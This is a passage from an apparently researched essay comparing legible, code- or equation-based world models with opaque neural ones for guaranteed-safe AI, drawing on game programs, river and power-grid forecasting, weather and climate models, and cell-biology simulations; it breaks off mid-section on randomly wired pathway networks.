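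The opaque competitor in these experiments was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. It lost all 200 games of backgammon and all 200 of generalized chess. All the backgammon losses and 189 of the chess losses were forfeits, which mostly indicate that it couldn't produce a valid move. The game software did not tell players which moves were legal. These results are a good reason to give a language model a rules engine, but they are little evidence of how a code world model would compare with a neural one.

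### A rule the tests never see

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, created a case in which nearly perfect accuracy hides a serious fault. He added a tiebreak to a small board game, based on the pieces each player has left. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of games between random players but around half of games between competent players. He then had a language model write the game from a description that omitted the tiebreak.

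The program passed its tests with 100% accuracy, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner went on to consider. But the planner scored 0.404 per game against an opponent with the true rules, where an equal opponent would have scored 0.495. A program usually passes such tests if random play rarely triggers the missing rule. The expected harm is

danger = play cost × (1 − *r*)^*N*,

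where the play cost is the loss in score from missing the rule (0.091 here), *r* is the chance that a random game triggers it, and *N* is the number of games in the test. With *r* = 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and it takes 119 games to get the chance of missing it below 5%. For a fault that shows up on one evening in 10,000, the same confidence would take 82 years of records from one substation.

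More data did not fix the program. The GPT-5 models in these experiments reliably turned written rules into code, but they did not infer the missing rule from examples, even those Aguilar Martín chose to show it. PoE-World's language model did infer rules from examples, but they were simple rules of movement, such as what happens when a player touches a ladder. For a power grid, this means an AI could probably write code for textbook physics but might miss that drivers override delays on frosty evenings, even if the records contain some of those evenings.

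Choosing the tests differently can expose faults that random play misses. In a second game, called Beacon, Aguilar Martín planted a fault by hand in the part of the program that infers hidden information. The program passed all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with one from a trusted planner exposed the fault. A systematic search for errors also found it, after examining 17 positions.

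That search is the closest thing to a critic in these experiments, although it tests the program rather than reading it. It can take exponentially long in larger games. An experimenter who has the true rules can also check any position, but a grid operator can't check a model against an evening that has never happened. Small games with complete written rules showed no gap of this kind, so the problem isn't universal.

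*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, states that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". A planner that uses a learned model tends to find plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, as it does with a translated model.

### Images, noise and shared causes

PoE-World learns from a list of objects, their positions and their velocities rather than from pixels. Another tool extracts this list from the game's memory. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct that tool by hand for each game, which made it impractical to test the whole Atari collection. Neural world models can learn directly from images, whereas PoE-World starts with a large part of the problem already solved.

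One approach combines code with a neural model. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a visual world in code, and a learned video model turns that state into realistic pictures. This keeps the rules readable. But judging a cable's condition from a photograph requires the reverse, inferring the state from a picture, and a neural network would probably have to do that.

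PoE-World represents randomness, but it assumes that once the past is known, each attribute of each object varies independently of the others. If a ball is equally likely to go up and left or down and right, the model gives each of the four diagonal directions a 25% chance, including the two that never happen. On a power grid, a verifier that assumed independence could approve unsafe plans, because its forecast band for total demand would be too narrow when different kinds of demand rise together. For example, if heat-pump and car demand each typically vary by 10 megawatts around the forecast, their total varies by about 14 if they are independent and by 20 if they always rise together.

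Interactions between parts are another difficulty. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided hidden quantities shared by many programs, such as how long the player has been falling, because adding one would mean revising every program at once. Instead, each program sees the full history and works out what it needs. On the grid, indoor temperature is one of these hidden quantities, since few people record it and it affects heating for hours. The workaround is reasonable when only a few programs need the hidden quantity. Results from the two Atari games don't show whether it would still work with hundreds of strongly interacting parts.

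### Declared mechanisms on rivers and power grids

All the systems discussed so far predict games. *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a structured model on measured river flows, as well as on simulated floods, water pipes and a power grid. People, rather than a language model, specify its parts, connections and equations from what they know of the field. The data only set certain numbers, such as how quickly a stretch of river drains.

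At each step, the change in a part is by default the sum of three terms:

change = *S* + *N* + *ε*·tanh(*R*/*ε*)

*S* is what the part would do by itself, *N* is the effect of the parts connected to it, and *R* is an optional correction from a small neural network, which makes the model a hybrid. *R* can never exceed *ε*. If *ε* is 2 megawatts and the network outputs a correction of 10, the model applies just under 2. The model then moves any impossible result, such as a negative flow, back into the allowed range. It records every term at every step, so an engineer can see how much of a forecast came from the opaque neural correction.

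For the river test, Wang and his co-authors used five gauges in the Potomac basin in the eastern United States. The table gives typical errors in cubic feet per second for forecasts 90 minutes ahead.

| Model | 29 calm days | Longer period with floods |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 22.8 | 892 |
| Declared mechanisms only | 37.4 | 136 |
| Declared mechanisms with correction | 29.3 | 108 |
| Best neural network tested | 96.9 | 2,261 |

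In calm weather, assuming that the flow would stay the same was the most accurate method. In the period with floods, the structured model did far better than every other method, which suggests that structure may help most in extreme conditions.

There are good reasons to be careful with this result. The longer period gave the models 254 days of training data instead of 18, but it also changed the conditions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The no-change forecast doesn't learn from data, so the extra training data can't explain why its error rose from 22.8 to 892. Its error was already 870 at 15 minutes, and it is odd for a flow to change that much in 15 minutes and hardly any further in the next 75. Somebody should check the data before relying on the comparison. The neural networks were also small and did worse than the no-change forecast, and a developer trying to build the best opaque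 forecaster would surely do better.

The power grid test used 54 nodes of a synthetic model of the Texas grid. The declared mechanisms were about as accurate as assuming no change and several times more accurate than the neural networks. Between 96% and 100% of the networks' predictions broke Kirchhoff's current law, which requires the current flowing into a point to equal the current flowing out, while none of the structured model's predictions did. But good results were to be expected, because the test data came from the same simplified power-flow equations that are written into the structured model. The test covers the wires, where legible equations already exist, but not the households.

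The opaque learned correction helped only when the declared mechanisms were biased. It reduced the river error by about a fifth in both periods but made the 30-minute grid error about four times larger. Adding a learned correction to a good legible model can therefore make the model less accurate, at least when there is little data to train the correction.

### Whether anyone could audit these programs

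The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a world model written as code as something that people can inspect, replay and verify independently of the language model. Anyone can open and run the file, but how much they understand depends partly on its length. PoE-World's more accurate program for part of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100 and wrongly predicts that the player can fly. Dividing PoE-World's code into small programs makes it more manageable, because only programs concerned with the same attribute can contradict each other directly.

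Neither Piriyakulkij and colleagues nor Lehrach and colleagues tested whether critics could find faults in the programs. Wang and colleagues came closer by planting six kinds of fault in their structured model, including a missing connection and a wrong delay. Their method tries a repair for each suspected fault and picks the one that reduces the error most. It found the right fault every time, while choosing the part with the largest error was right 33% of the time. However, the right repair was always among the candidates. A critic would have no such list for a fault nobody had thought of, which is also when an obfuscated argument is most likely.

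Fitting to data can also change what a part means. In PoE-World, for example, one rule predicts a velocity of −2 when the player presses left, and another predicts 0 when the player touches a wall. Suppose these are the only possible velocities, and the first rule gives −2 a probability of 90% while the second gives 0 a probability of 80%. If both rules have a weight of 1, a player who presses left while touching a wall has a 69% chance of moving. If the second rule has a weight of 2, the chance is 36%. The text of the rules is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the text can't tell which outcome is more likely under the model. The system also fits all the weights together, so correcting one rule may require changing the weights of others, as with the heat-pump and car blocks tuned to match total demand.

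The structured model has a milder form of the same problem. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a simulated spring a stiffness of 1.5 when the true value was 2.0. The learned correction halved the forecast error, but the stated stiffness was still wrong. An auditor could see from the record that the correction was large and ask why. A wrong value among the fitted numbers would be harder to detect, because different combinations can sometimes produce nearly the same forecasts. Wang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the data can identify the true values.

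The game programs that Lehrach and his co-authors produced are easier to check because they contain discrete rules and no fitted weights. A reader can compare the function that lists legal chess moves with the rule book, and the contents of the scoring function don't affect the result. A model of household demand would need many numbers fitted to data, and there is no rule book to compare it with.

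## Weather and climate: equations, neural networks and hybrids compared

Unlike household demand, the atmosphere follows equations that physicists worked out long ago. These equations describe moving air, heat and water vapour, and forecasting centres have spent decades turning them into programs. Neural networks that contain none of the equations now forecast the same weather, and anyone can score both kinds of model against what happened.

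### Equations on a grid

A conventional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and tracks the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each. It uses the equations of motion to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes, then repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. In a climate model the boxes are often 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Clouds are much smaller, so modellers add formulas called parameterizations, which estimate the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes from each box's average conditions.

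Beucler, Grundner and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value*, describe the formula that the German climate model ICON uses for cloud cover. Clouds begin to form when the relative humidity *h* passes a critical value *c*, and they fill the box when it reaches *s*. In between, the share of the box under cloud is

*C* = 1 − √((*s* − *h*) / (*s* − *c*)).

If *c* is 80% and *s* is 100%, a box at 95% humidity is half covered. The formula has four adjustable constants for land and four for sea, and an expert can say what each one does.

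*Futures of climate modeling* describes how climate models began with the physics of air and ocean and later added ice, land and chemistry. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) write in *Multi model ensembles in climate science* that one such model is several million lines of code long.

A learned forecaster replaces the equations and formulas with a single function fitted to past weather. Two well-known examples, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, have about 37 million and 256 million parameters, none of which represents a cloud or a front. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Pangu-Weather uses networks that predict the weather 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours ahead and chains their predictions to reach later dates. It learned from the 1979 to 2017 portion of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.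 Once trained, such a network produces a forecast in minutes on one graphics chip, while the conventional model needs a supercomputer.

Weather forecasting and climate projection provide very different evidence. Forecasters can score a weather forecast within days, and chaos limits equation-based and neural models in the same way. Nobody can yet score a climate projection for 2080, and modellers have already used much of the historical record to tune their models.

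### Scores in 2022's weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs what many meteorologists regard as the best physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The centre runs the model many times from slightly different starting points, and the spread of this ensemble of forecasts gives probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of the IFS ensemble with that of two Google neural networks, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, which also produce ensembles, in forecasting temperature over land for 2022. The comparison also includes the IFS with a standard statistical correction, which fits a bell curve to the ensemble using the model's past errors.

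| Forecast | Overall error, three days ahead | Error in the chance of a heat record, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | baseline | baseline | 39–45% |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9–17% |

The last column gives the range for forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

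The correction is simple enough to explain to an engineer, and it closes more than half of the gap in error between the physical model and the better network. WeatherNext 2's overall error is 25% below the raw IFS's. Compared with the corrected IFS, its error is only about 13% lower, and WeatherGen's is 3 or 4% lower. The correction also reduces the error for records by 14%, but it makes the forecast probability of records too high. Only about 72 records occurred for every 100 that the corrected forecasts implied, while both networks came within 6% of the right number.

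### Record-breaking weather

A network learns from past weather, so it might fail in unprecedented weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for every case in 2018 and 2020 when the temperature or wind at a point on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the European model.

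Over all days, the networks mostly beat HRES. On record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if each network had a soft limit near the most extreme value in its training data. Zhang and colleagues think HRES did better because it uses physical equations, which still hold when a temperature is unprecedented. They also found that the networks tended to go wrong on the same events, which makes one network less useful as a critic of another that learned from the same data.

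Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair, because HRES and these networks produce different kinds of forecast. Suppose that on certain days the temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, and the old record is 40°C. A network trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 39°C, so it never forecasts a record, although the temperature exceeds 40°C on half of these days. HRES simulates one possible afternoon, so it will sometimes forecast 42°C.

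That explains why the networks forecast too few records, but it can't fully explain their larger errors. If HRES forecast 36 or 42 at random, its forecasts for the 42-degree days would also average 39, and its typical error on those days would be 4.2 degrees, compared with 3 for the network. For HRES to do better, its forecasts must have contained information about those days that the networks' forecasts lacked, or the scoring must have favoured it.

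There is some evidence that the scoring affected the result, at least for temperature. Zhang and colleagues scored the networks against ERA5 and HRES against the analyses from which its own forecasts start, as is usual. But they chose the record days from ERA5, and HRES's analyses were slightly less extreme on those days. In another test, they scored HRES and operational versions of two networks against the same analyses, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, re-examined the 2020 forecasts using each dataset in turn to score all the models. For temperature records two days ahead, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when scored against HRES's analyses. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so that part of the finding holds up better.

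The datasets often disagree about which heat records occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the European analyses, with 317,268 in both. They therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. In three-day forecasts, WeatherNext 2's error in the probability of a record was 10% lower than the IFS's. Even so, for each neural network, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in its ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

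Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on weather records set in 2022. Two days ahead, their scores for heat records were 18–34% better than those of the IFS, and 55–62% better for heat that beat the old record by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation. These scores count false alarms as well as missed records. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on ordinary heat records came from days without a record, when it gave a record a lower probability than the IFS did. On days when a record fell, its forecasts were 3% worse than those of the IFS. In the most extreme cases they were 18% worse, though there were only 28 such cases.

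False alarms make a power company hold back capacity it could have used, while a missed record-breaking event can overload a line. A safety specification would mostly concern the missed records. On that measure, physical and learned models are still close for heat, and for wind the comparison depends heavily on the network.

### Why these gaps are not the accuracy cost

The weather comparisons don't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring legible structure, because they don't give the legible and opaque models the same data or computing power. The networks were trained on ERA5, which the European centre made with an older version of the IFS. Most of them also start each forecast from a physical model's estimate of the current weather. The opaque models therefore depend on decades of work on the legible one, and their scores don't show how well they would do without it.

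The effort put into reducing forecast error also differs, since developers trained the networks directly for that goal, while the IFS gets its equations from physics. The statistical correction makes up for some of this difference, but forecasting centres use more elaborate corrections than the one Wessel and colleagues tested. Resolution differs too. HRES uses a 0.1-degree grid and ERA5 a 0.25-degree grid, and the centre has increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022.

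The IFS is also not the best legible model anyone could write. Its developers wanted accurate forecasts and had no reason to make every part easy for an outsider to check. A model written for auditors might be less accurate than the IFS, or it might be more accurate if an AI found better formulas for the clouds.

### A straight line against deep networks

A climate model can take weeks to simulate a century, so researchers build fast imitations called emulators. The simplest kind, linear pattern scaling, predicts the change at each place as a linear function of global average temperature. If the Arctic warms by 3 degrees for every degree of global warming, the emulator predicts 6 degrees of Arctic warming for 2 degrees of global warming.

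*The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens et al., 2024) tested this method on ClimateBench, a standard test for climate emulators. The method predicted regional rainfall better than the deep networks, even though rainfall is known to behave nonlinearly.

Noise partly explains why legibility doesn't seem to reduce accuracy here. Every run of a climate model has its own wet and dry years, unrelated to the long-term trend. ClimateBench averages three runs, which leaves about 58% of that random variation, while an average of 50 runs would leave about 14%. A flexible network fits some of this noise, which a straight line mostly can't do. Lütjens and colleagues used a set of 50 runs to show that more noise in the training data tends to favour the straight line. This is the estimation error described earlier, and a network trained on enough runs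 might well be more accurate than the straight line.

Both emulators also learned only to imitate a climate model, so even a perfect imitation would repeat the model's errors, such as a wrong projection of rainfall in 2080.

### An equation for cloud cover

The cleanest measurements of lost accuracy come from studies of single processes, where researchers can fit formulas and networks to the same data. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner and colleagues (2023) averaged a simulation with a grid of about 2.5 kilometres, fine enough to represent storms, over boxes about 80 kilometres wide. They then tried to predict the fraction of each box covered by cloud, using averaged variables such as humidity and temperature.

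The researchers began with neural networks, adding one input at a time to see which helped most. The first five they selected were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change of humidity with height. They gave these to programs that search for equations by repeatedly altering and recombining candidates. The programs produced about 600 equations, and the researchers kept those that were accurate, readable and consistent with most of the physical rules on their list. One rule was that cloud cover must not fall when humidity rises.

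The best equation is a sum of three terms:

*f* = *I*₁(humidity, temperature) + *I*₂(change of humidity with height) + *I*₃(cloud water, cloud ice).

The model sets *f* to zero if it is negative and to 100% if it exceeds 100%. It assigns no cloud to a box without cloud water or ice.

The table compares it with other models. The figure for ICON's formula comes from Beucler and colleagues, who retuned the formula to the same data. Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points of cloud cover. The parameter counts for the networks are estimates from their design.

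| Model | Adjustable numbers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| ICON's existing formula | 8 | up to 25 |
| Best polynomial | at most 12 | 13.8 |
| Discovered equation | 11 | 10.2 |
| Network with the same five inputs | about 1,000 | 8.1 |
| Network with 24 inputs | about 10,000 | 5.5 |

The discovered equation has less than half the error of the human-written formula, and the best network cuts the equation's error by nearly half. In squared error, the equation scores 104, the five-input network about 66 and the best network 31. Roughly half of the gap between the equation and the best network comes from the shape of the function, and the other half from the best network's 19 additional inputs. An equation with more inputs might close some of the gap, but the search programs can handle only a few.

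Grundner and colleagues also fitted a separate equation to each of four types of cloud. Together, these equations had 33 adjustable numbers and a squared error of about 113 over the whole dataset, slightly worse than the single equation's.

The legible equation needed much less data to adapt than the neural network, but it was less accurate when data was plentiful, as the theory of estimation error predicts. Grundner and colleagues retrained the models on ERA5, whose clouds contain quite different amounts of water and ice. After training on one vertical column of air at one moment, the equation's squared error was 148 and the five-input network's was 200. With 100 columns at more than a thousand moments, the equation's error was about 62 and the network's was about 29.

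By reading the equation, the researchers also learned that it responds almost four times as strongly to cloud ice as to the same amount of cloud water. They traced this to ice spreading thinly over a large area while water collects in smaller patches. They could also see that the equation broke the humidity rule in about 1% of cases, and they added a condition to prevent this. Finding that fault in a network with 10,000 parameters would have taken much more testing.

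### More curves of error against size

Beucler and colleagues plotted error against parameter count for two other processes, one of which was the heating of the air by sunlight. The difficult cases have several layers of cloud, and general-purpose networks that ignored the order of the layers had squared errors of about 0.7 to 1.0 on them. A network that passes information up and down through the layers, as the physical equations do, had an error below 0.1 with 54,786 parameters. Competing networks needed about ten times as many. Here structure borrowed from physics made the model smaller without making it less accurate, though what the network computes at each layer is still opaque.

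The other process was tropical rain. Networks given only the averages over a large box never got their squared error below 0.4, whether they had 30,000 parameters or 600,000. Adding data on how moisture varied inside the box brought the error below 0.04, but this took over a million parameters. Adding the averages from the previous half hour instead brought it to about 0.1 with a tenth as many parameters. The missing information mattered far more than the size of the model. A world model's author could likewise wrongly blame legibility for an error that comes from leaving out a measurement.

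Parameter count is also a poor measure of how easily someone can check a model. Grundner and colleagues acknowledge that *ax* and sin(exp(*ax*)) are equally simple by this measure. Beucler and colleagues found small cloud models with misleading parts. In one polynomial, a term that multiplies cloud water by cloud ice lowers the predicted cloud cover as both increase. They concluded that the term corrects for errors elsewhere in the formula and doesn't describe how clouds behave, so an auditor could read the polynomial quickly and still misunderstand clouds.

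### Hybrids

Physicists have good equations for the motion of air but poor ones for clouds, so it makes sense to keep the good equations and learn the rest. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) did this with NeuralGCM, which they describe in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. A conventional solver handles the large-scale motion of the air. For each vertical column, a neural network estimates the combined effect of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale mixing, and adds it to the solver's result. They trained the network with the solver running so that its corrections would still work after several days of simulated weather.

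NeuralGCM's forecasts were competitive with those of purely learned models and of the European ensemble. When given sea temperatures, it could also track the Earth's average temperature over decades. But it did not extrapolate to substantially warmer climates, so its equations alone did not make it reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

An auditor could check the solver against textbook physics. The network would be harder to check because it outputs only the total effect on each column of atmosphere, so the auditor could not test its treatment of clouds separately from its treatment of radiation. The network may also have learned to cancel errors in the solver, in which case correcting the solver would make the forecasts worse.

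*Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) describes a newer hybrid, in which researchers put the discovered cloud equation into ICON's atmosphere model. Every part of this hybrid is readable. But the researchers retuned the equation's constants inside the running model, and some of them changed a great deal. For example, the constant for the contribution of average humidity and temperature fell from 0.44 to 0.12.

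For a box with average humidity and temperature, no change of humidity with height, and 10 milligrams of cloud ice in each kilogram of air, the equation gives 41% cloud cover with the original constants and 8% with the retuned ones. The change may be justified, since the atmosphere model's humidity and ice need not match those of the fine-grid simulation. But in that case the retuned constants partly describe the rest of the model, and an expert who had checked the equation against the simulation would have to check it again, this time using the whole model.

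### Modules that modellers tune together

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that when a complex climate model produces a wrong simulation, it is generally extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to say which module is at fault. The modules have names and documented purposes, but they affect one another at every step, and modellers adjust them to work together. Lenhard and Winsberg call this holism, because observations test the model only as a whole. In their terms, as reported in the conference paper *Fixing High-ECS Models*, the models have "fuzzy modularity", which makes them "analytically impenetrable".

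Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the erosion of modularity*, attributes this erosion to three working practices. Modellers replace a process with an approximate formula, whose best constants depend on the grid and on the other formulas. They tune those constants until the whole model gives the right result, which can hide one error behind another. They also add kludges, quick fixes that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Lenhard thinks all three are to some extent unavoidable in a complex simulation.

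This is a serious problem for guaranteed-safe AI, because it occurs even in these models, which people wrote and whose parts they gave meanings. The heat-pump and car blocks tuned to match total demand had the same fault, but a year of heat-pump readings could expose it. Climate scientists often have no separate measurement of what a module is supposed to produce. An AI that writes a world model and fits all its constants to the final forecasts would be repeating, at greater speed, the practice that Lenhard criticises.

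O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do diagnose errors in climate models despite the models' complexity. They may have a working knowledge of how the models behave that they can't fully put into words. O'Loughlin recommends that they state in advance which errors they expect and collect known errors in an "error repertoire" to guide later diagnoses.

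Some recent state-of-the-art models gave unsuitable values for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. *Fixing High-ECS Models* examines whether scientists can find the cause and repair such models piece by piece. If they can, Lenhard and Winsberg were too pessimistic about what modules allow, even if the work is slow.

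I find O'Loughlin's reply convincing about what experts can do, but less reassuring about audits. A feeling that the clouds look wrong is as hard to convey to a judge as the physicists' intuitions were in Barnes and Christiano's debates. The critic would need evidence that anyone can follow, such as a rerun in which replacing one module makes the error disappear. Even that can mislead if two errors cancel, as they did in the heat-pump and car blocks.

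Climate scientists also protect themselves by using many models. Jebeile and Crucifix report general agreement that projections should not rely on a single model. Lenhard and Winsberg expect models to keep disagreeing. A verifier that checked plans against all the models would still miss any error they all share.

The knowledge that O'Loughlin describes took decades to build up, and the models changed slowly enough for people to learn how they behaved. An AI could rewrite a power-grid model every week, which would leave engineers little time to learn how each version fails, unless new versions kept most of the old parts and their constants.

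## Cell biology: mechanistic, pathway-structured and opaque models compared

Cell biologists have no equations for most of what a cell does, whereas climate scientists can start with known equations for the motion of air. Biologists have had to discover the cell's parts and rules by experiment. Some build simulations from known mechanisms, some build neural networks whose connections follow a map of known biology, and others train large networks on measurements alone.

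### Why cells look entangled

A gene is a stretch of DNA. A cell copies an active gene into RNA and usually uses the RNA to build a protein. Proteins carry out most of the cell's functions, including switching other genes on and off, so a change to one gene can affect a long chain of others.

Many proteins have more than one job, and most processes draw on the same supplies. In the simulated bacterium in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026), how fast the cell copies its DNA depends on how many DNA building blocks it has at that moment. Metabolism makes those building blocks, so a fault in the metabolism part of a model could show up as slow DNA copying.

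Biologists also lack much of the data they need. *From cultured to uncultured genome sequences* (2015) explains that detailed whole-cell models weren't feasible for most microbes because nobody knew what many of their genes and proteins did or how fast their enzymes worked.

### Epistasis

Epistasis means that the effect of one gene depends on another. Suppose two genes make interchangeable enzymes, and a yeast cell that loses either gene grows 5% more slowly. If the effects added up, a cell that lost both would grow 10% more slowly. But if the cell needs at least one of the two enzymes to live, losing both kills it. A model that only adds up separate gene effects can't represent this, so how much accuracy it loses depends on how much epistasis there is.

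Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, looked for epistasis in an earlier experiment on a line of human leukaemia cells. The experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes together. For each pair A and B, the additive forecast of every other gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is

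*y*(A and B) = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(neither).

Forecasting 1,000 genes for each pair gave 124,000 comparisons. In 5,035 of them, or about 4%, the measured activity differed from the sum by more than noise would explain. The most common interaction was buffering, in which the two changes together have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

So most effects were additive, but 4% is still about 40 genes per pair, and a safety specification might concern one of them. The experiment covered only 124 of the 4,950 possible pairs and would have missed interactions too small to distinguish from noise.

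The geneticist Joshua Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2015 how much variation gene interactions explain, which a count of interactions doesn't show. They crossed two strains of yeast and measured 20 traits in thousands of offspring. On average, separate gene effects explained 43% of the variation in a trait, and interactions between pairs explained another 9%. An additive model would therefore capture about five sixths of what single genes and pairs explain together.

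This kind of figure can understate how much the parts of a system interact. If a cell dies only when genes A and B are both faulty, and each is independently faulty in half of all cells, the best additive model still explains two thirds of the variation in survival, even though the mechanism is entirely an interaction.

### Simulating a whole cell

Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first whole-cell model in 2012. It simulates *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the model has 1,900 parameters drawn from over 900 publications, and its code is nearly 3,000 pages long.

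The model divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and gives each one a submodel that uses whatever mathematics suits it. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes how each submodel runs independently for one simulated second at a time. The submodels connect through 16 shared variables that record the cell's state, as *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* explains.

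This is close to the legible structure that guaranteed-safe AI asks for. Every submodel has a stated meaning, and the number of possible connections grows only in proportion to the number of submodels, because they all connect to one shared record. The connections carry more than 16 values, though, because the record includes the number of copies of each protein. Running the submodels separately also creates problems between them. For example, if two processes each need 600 of the cell's last 1,000 energy-carrying molecules in the same second, the model needs a rule for sharing them.

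The model's developers simulated 128 ordinary cells, and *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports complete agreement with experiments on the cell's doubling time, composition and active genes. This agreement is strong evidence only for quantities the developers had not used to set the parameters. Finding the right parameters is also slow, because each run takes about a day on one processor core. Trying 1,000 settings would take that core almost three years.

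The latest simulation is of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers have stripped down to 493 genes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) follow its molecules in space as well as time as the cell grows, copies its DNA and divides. Simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days of computing time, according to *A bacterial cell, simulated molecule by molecule, lives its full life cycle* (2026).

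The simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, or about 2%, according to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). The team had repeatedly tested the simulation against experiments and refined it, and had used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows, so the two-minute error partly reflects how well they fitted the model. Connecting two parts was again difficult. One of the developers told R&D World that a last big hurdle was working out how the membrane and the DNA affect each other when both are moving.

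Other researchers have found that some results of earlier simulations of this kind came from how the models were built. In the real cell, the DNA spreads through the whole interior. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) points out that two earlier models placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them, left out most other proteins and then fitted the DNA into the remaining space. The DNA was therefore bound to fill the simulated cell, whatever makes it spread in the real one. An auditor who only compared the simulated cell with a microscope image would have approved the model, but one who read the construction steps could have found the problem, which is an argument for legible structure.

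Even the smallest cells have parts that nobody can describe mechanistically. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026) reports that about 15% of the genes in a close relative of JCVI-syn3.0 have unknown functions, although the cell needs nearly all of them.

None of this measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring legible structure. Measuring that would require an opaque model of the same cell trained on the same measurements. A neural network would have little to learn from, because much of the evidence consists of separate facts in hundreds of papers about different molecules. An AI author could help most with reading 900 publications and turning them into submodels, which took people a great deal of labour. Auditing the result would take less labour. At 20 pages an hour, someone could read 3,000 pages of code in 150 hours, though checking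 it would take much more than one reading.

### Neural networks wired like a pathway map

A less laborious way to use biological knowledge is to base a neural network's permitted connections on it. DCell, an early example, uses yeast's genes to predict how fast it will grow. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) describes DCell's neurons as representing subsystems listed in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do.

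P-NET does something similar for cancer patients. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* explains its layers:

1. The first layer takes in the patient's molecular data.
2. The second has one neuron per gene, with exactly three inputs: whether the gene has a mutation, extra copies or missing copies.
3. The next five stand for pathways and larger processes from a database called Reactome. A pathway is a group of molecules that carry out a task together.

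The developers impose the wiring by multiplying each weight by 1 if the database lists the connection and by 0 if it doesn't. A gene that belongs to three of 1,000 pathways keeps three of its 1,000 weights. Training sets the values of the weights that remain.

These restrictions seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), a critical review, finds that biologically wired networks perform similarly to denser ones. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (2020), the best ordinary network had 151 times as many connections as the biologically wired one. The review also describes a biologically wired network for predicting drug responses that became more accurate after pruning, while using up to 90% fewer genes.

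This strongly supports legible structure if the neurons represent the pathways they are named after. Researchers can test whether they do by giving the network a false pathway map.

### Replacing the map with a random one

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) took published pathway-based networks with available code and replaced the pathway information in each with random associations of the same sparsity. A neuron that had represented a pathway now got its inputs from an arbitrary set of genes. They trained each version 20 times.

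The random versions did at least as well in every case, and significantly better in three models. To check that this didn't depend on one particular random map, Caranzano and colleagues generated 30 random maps for five of the models and got consistent results. When they varied the share of missing connections between 60% and 99%, the share implied by the real pathways was never better than the best alternative, and in two models it was clearly worse.

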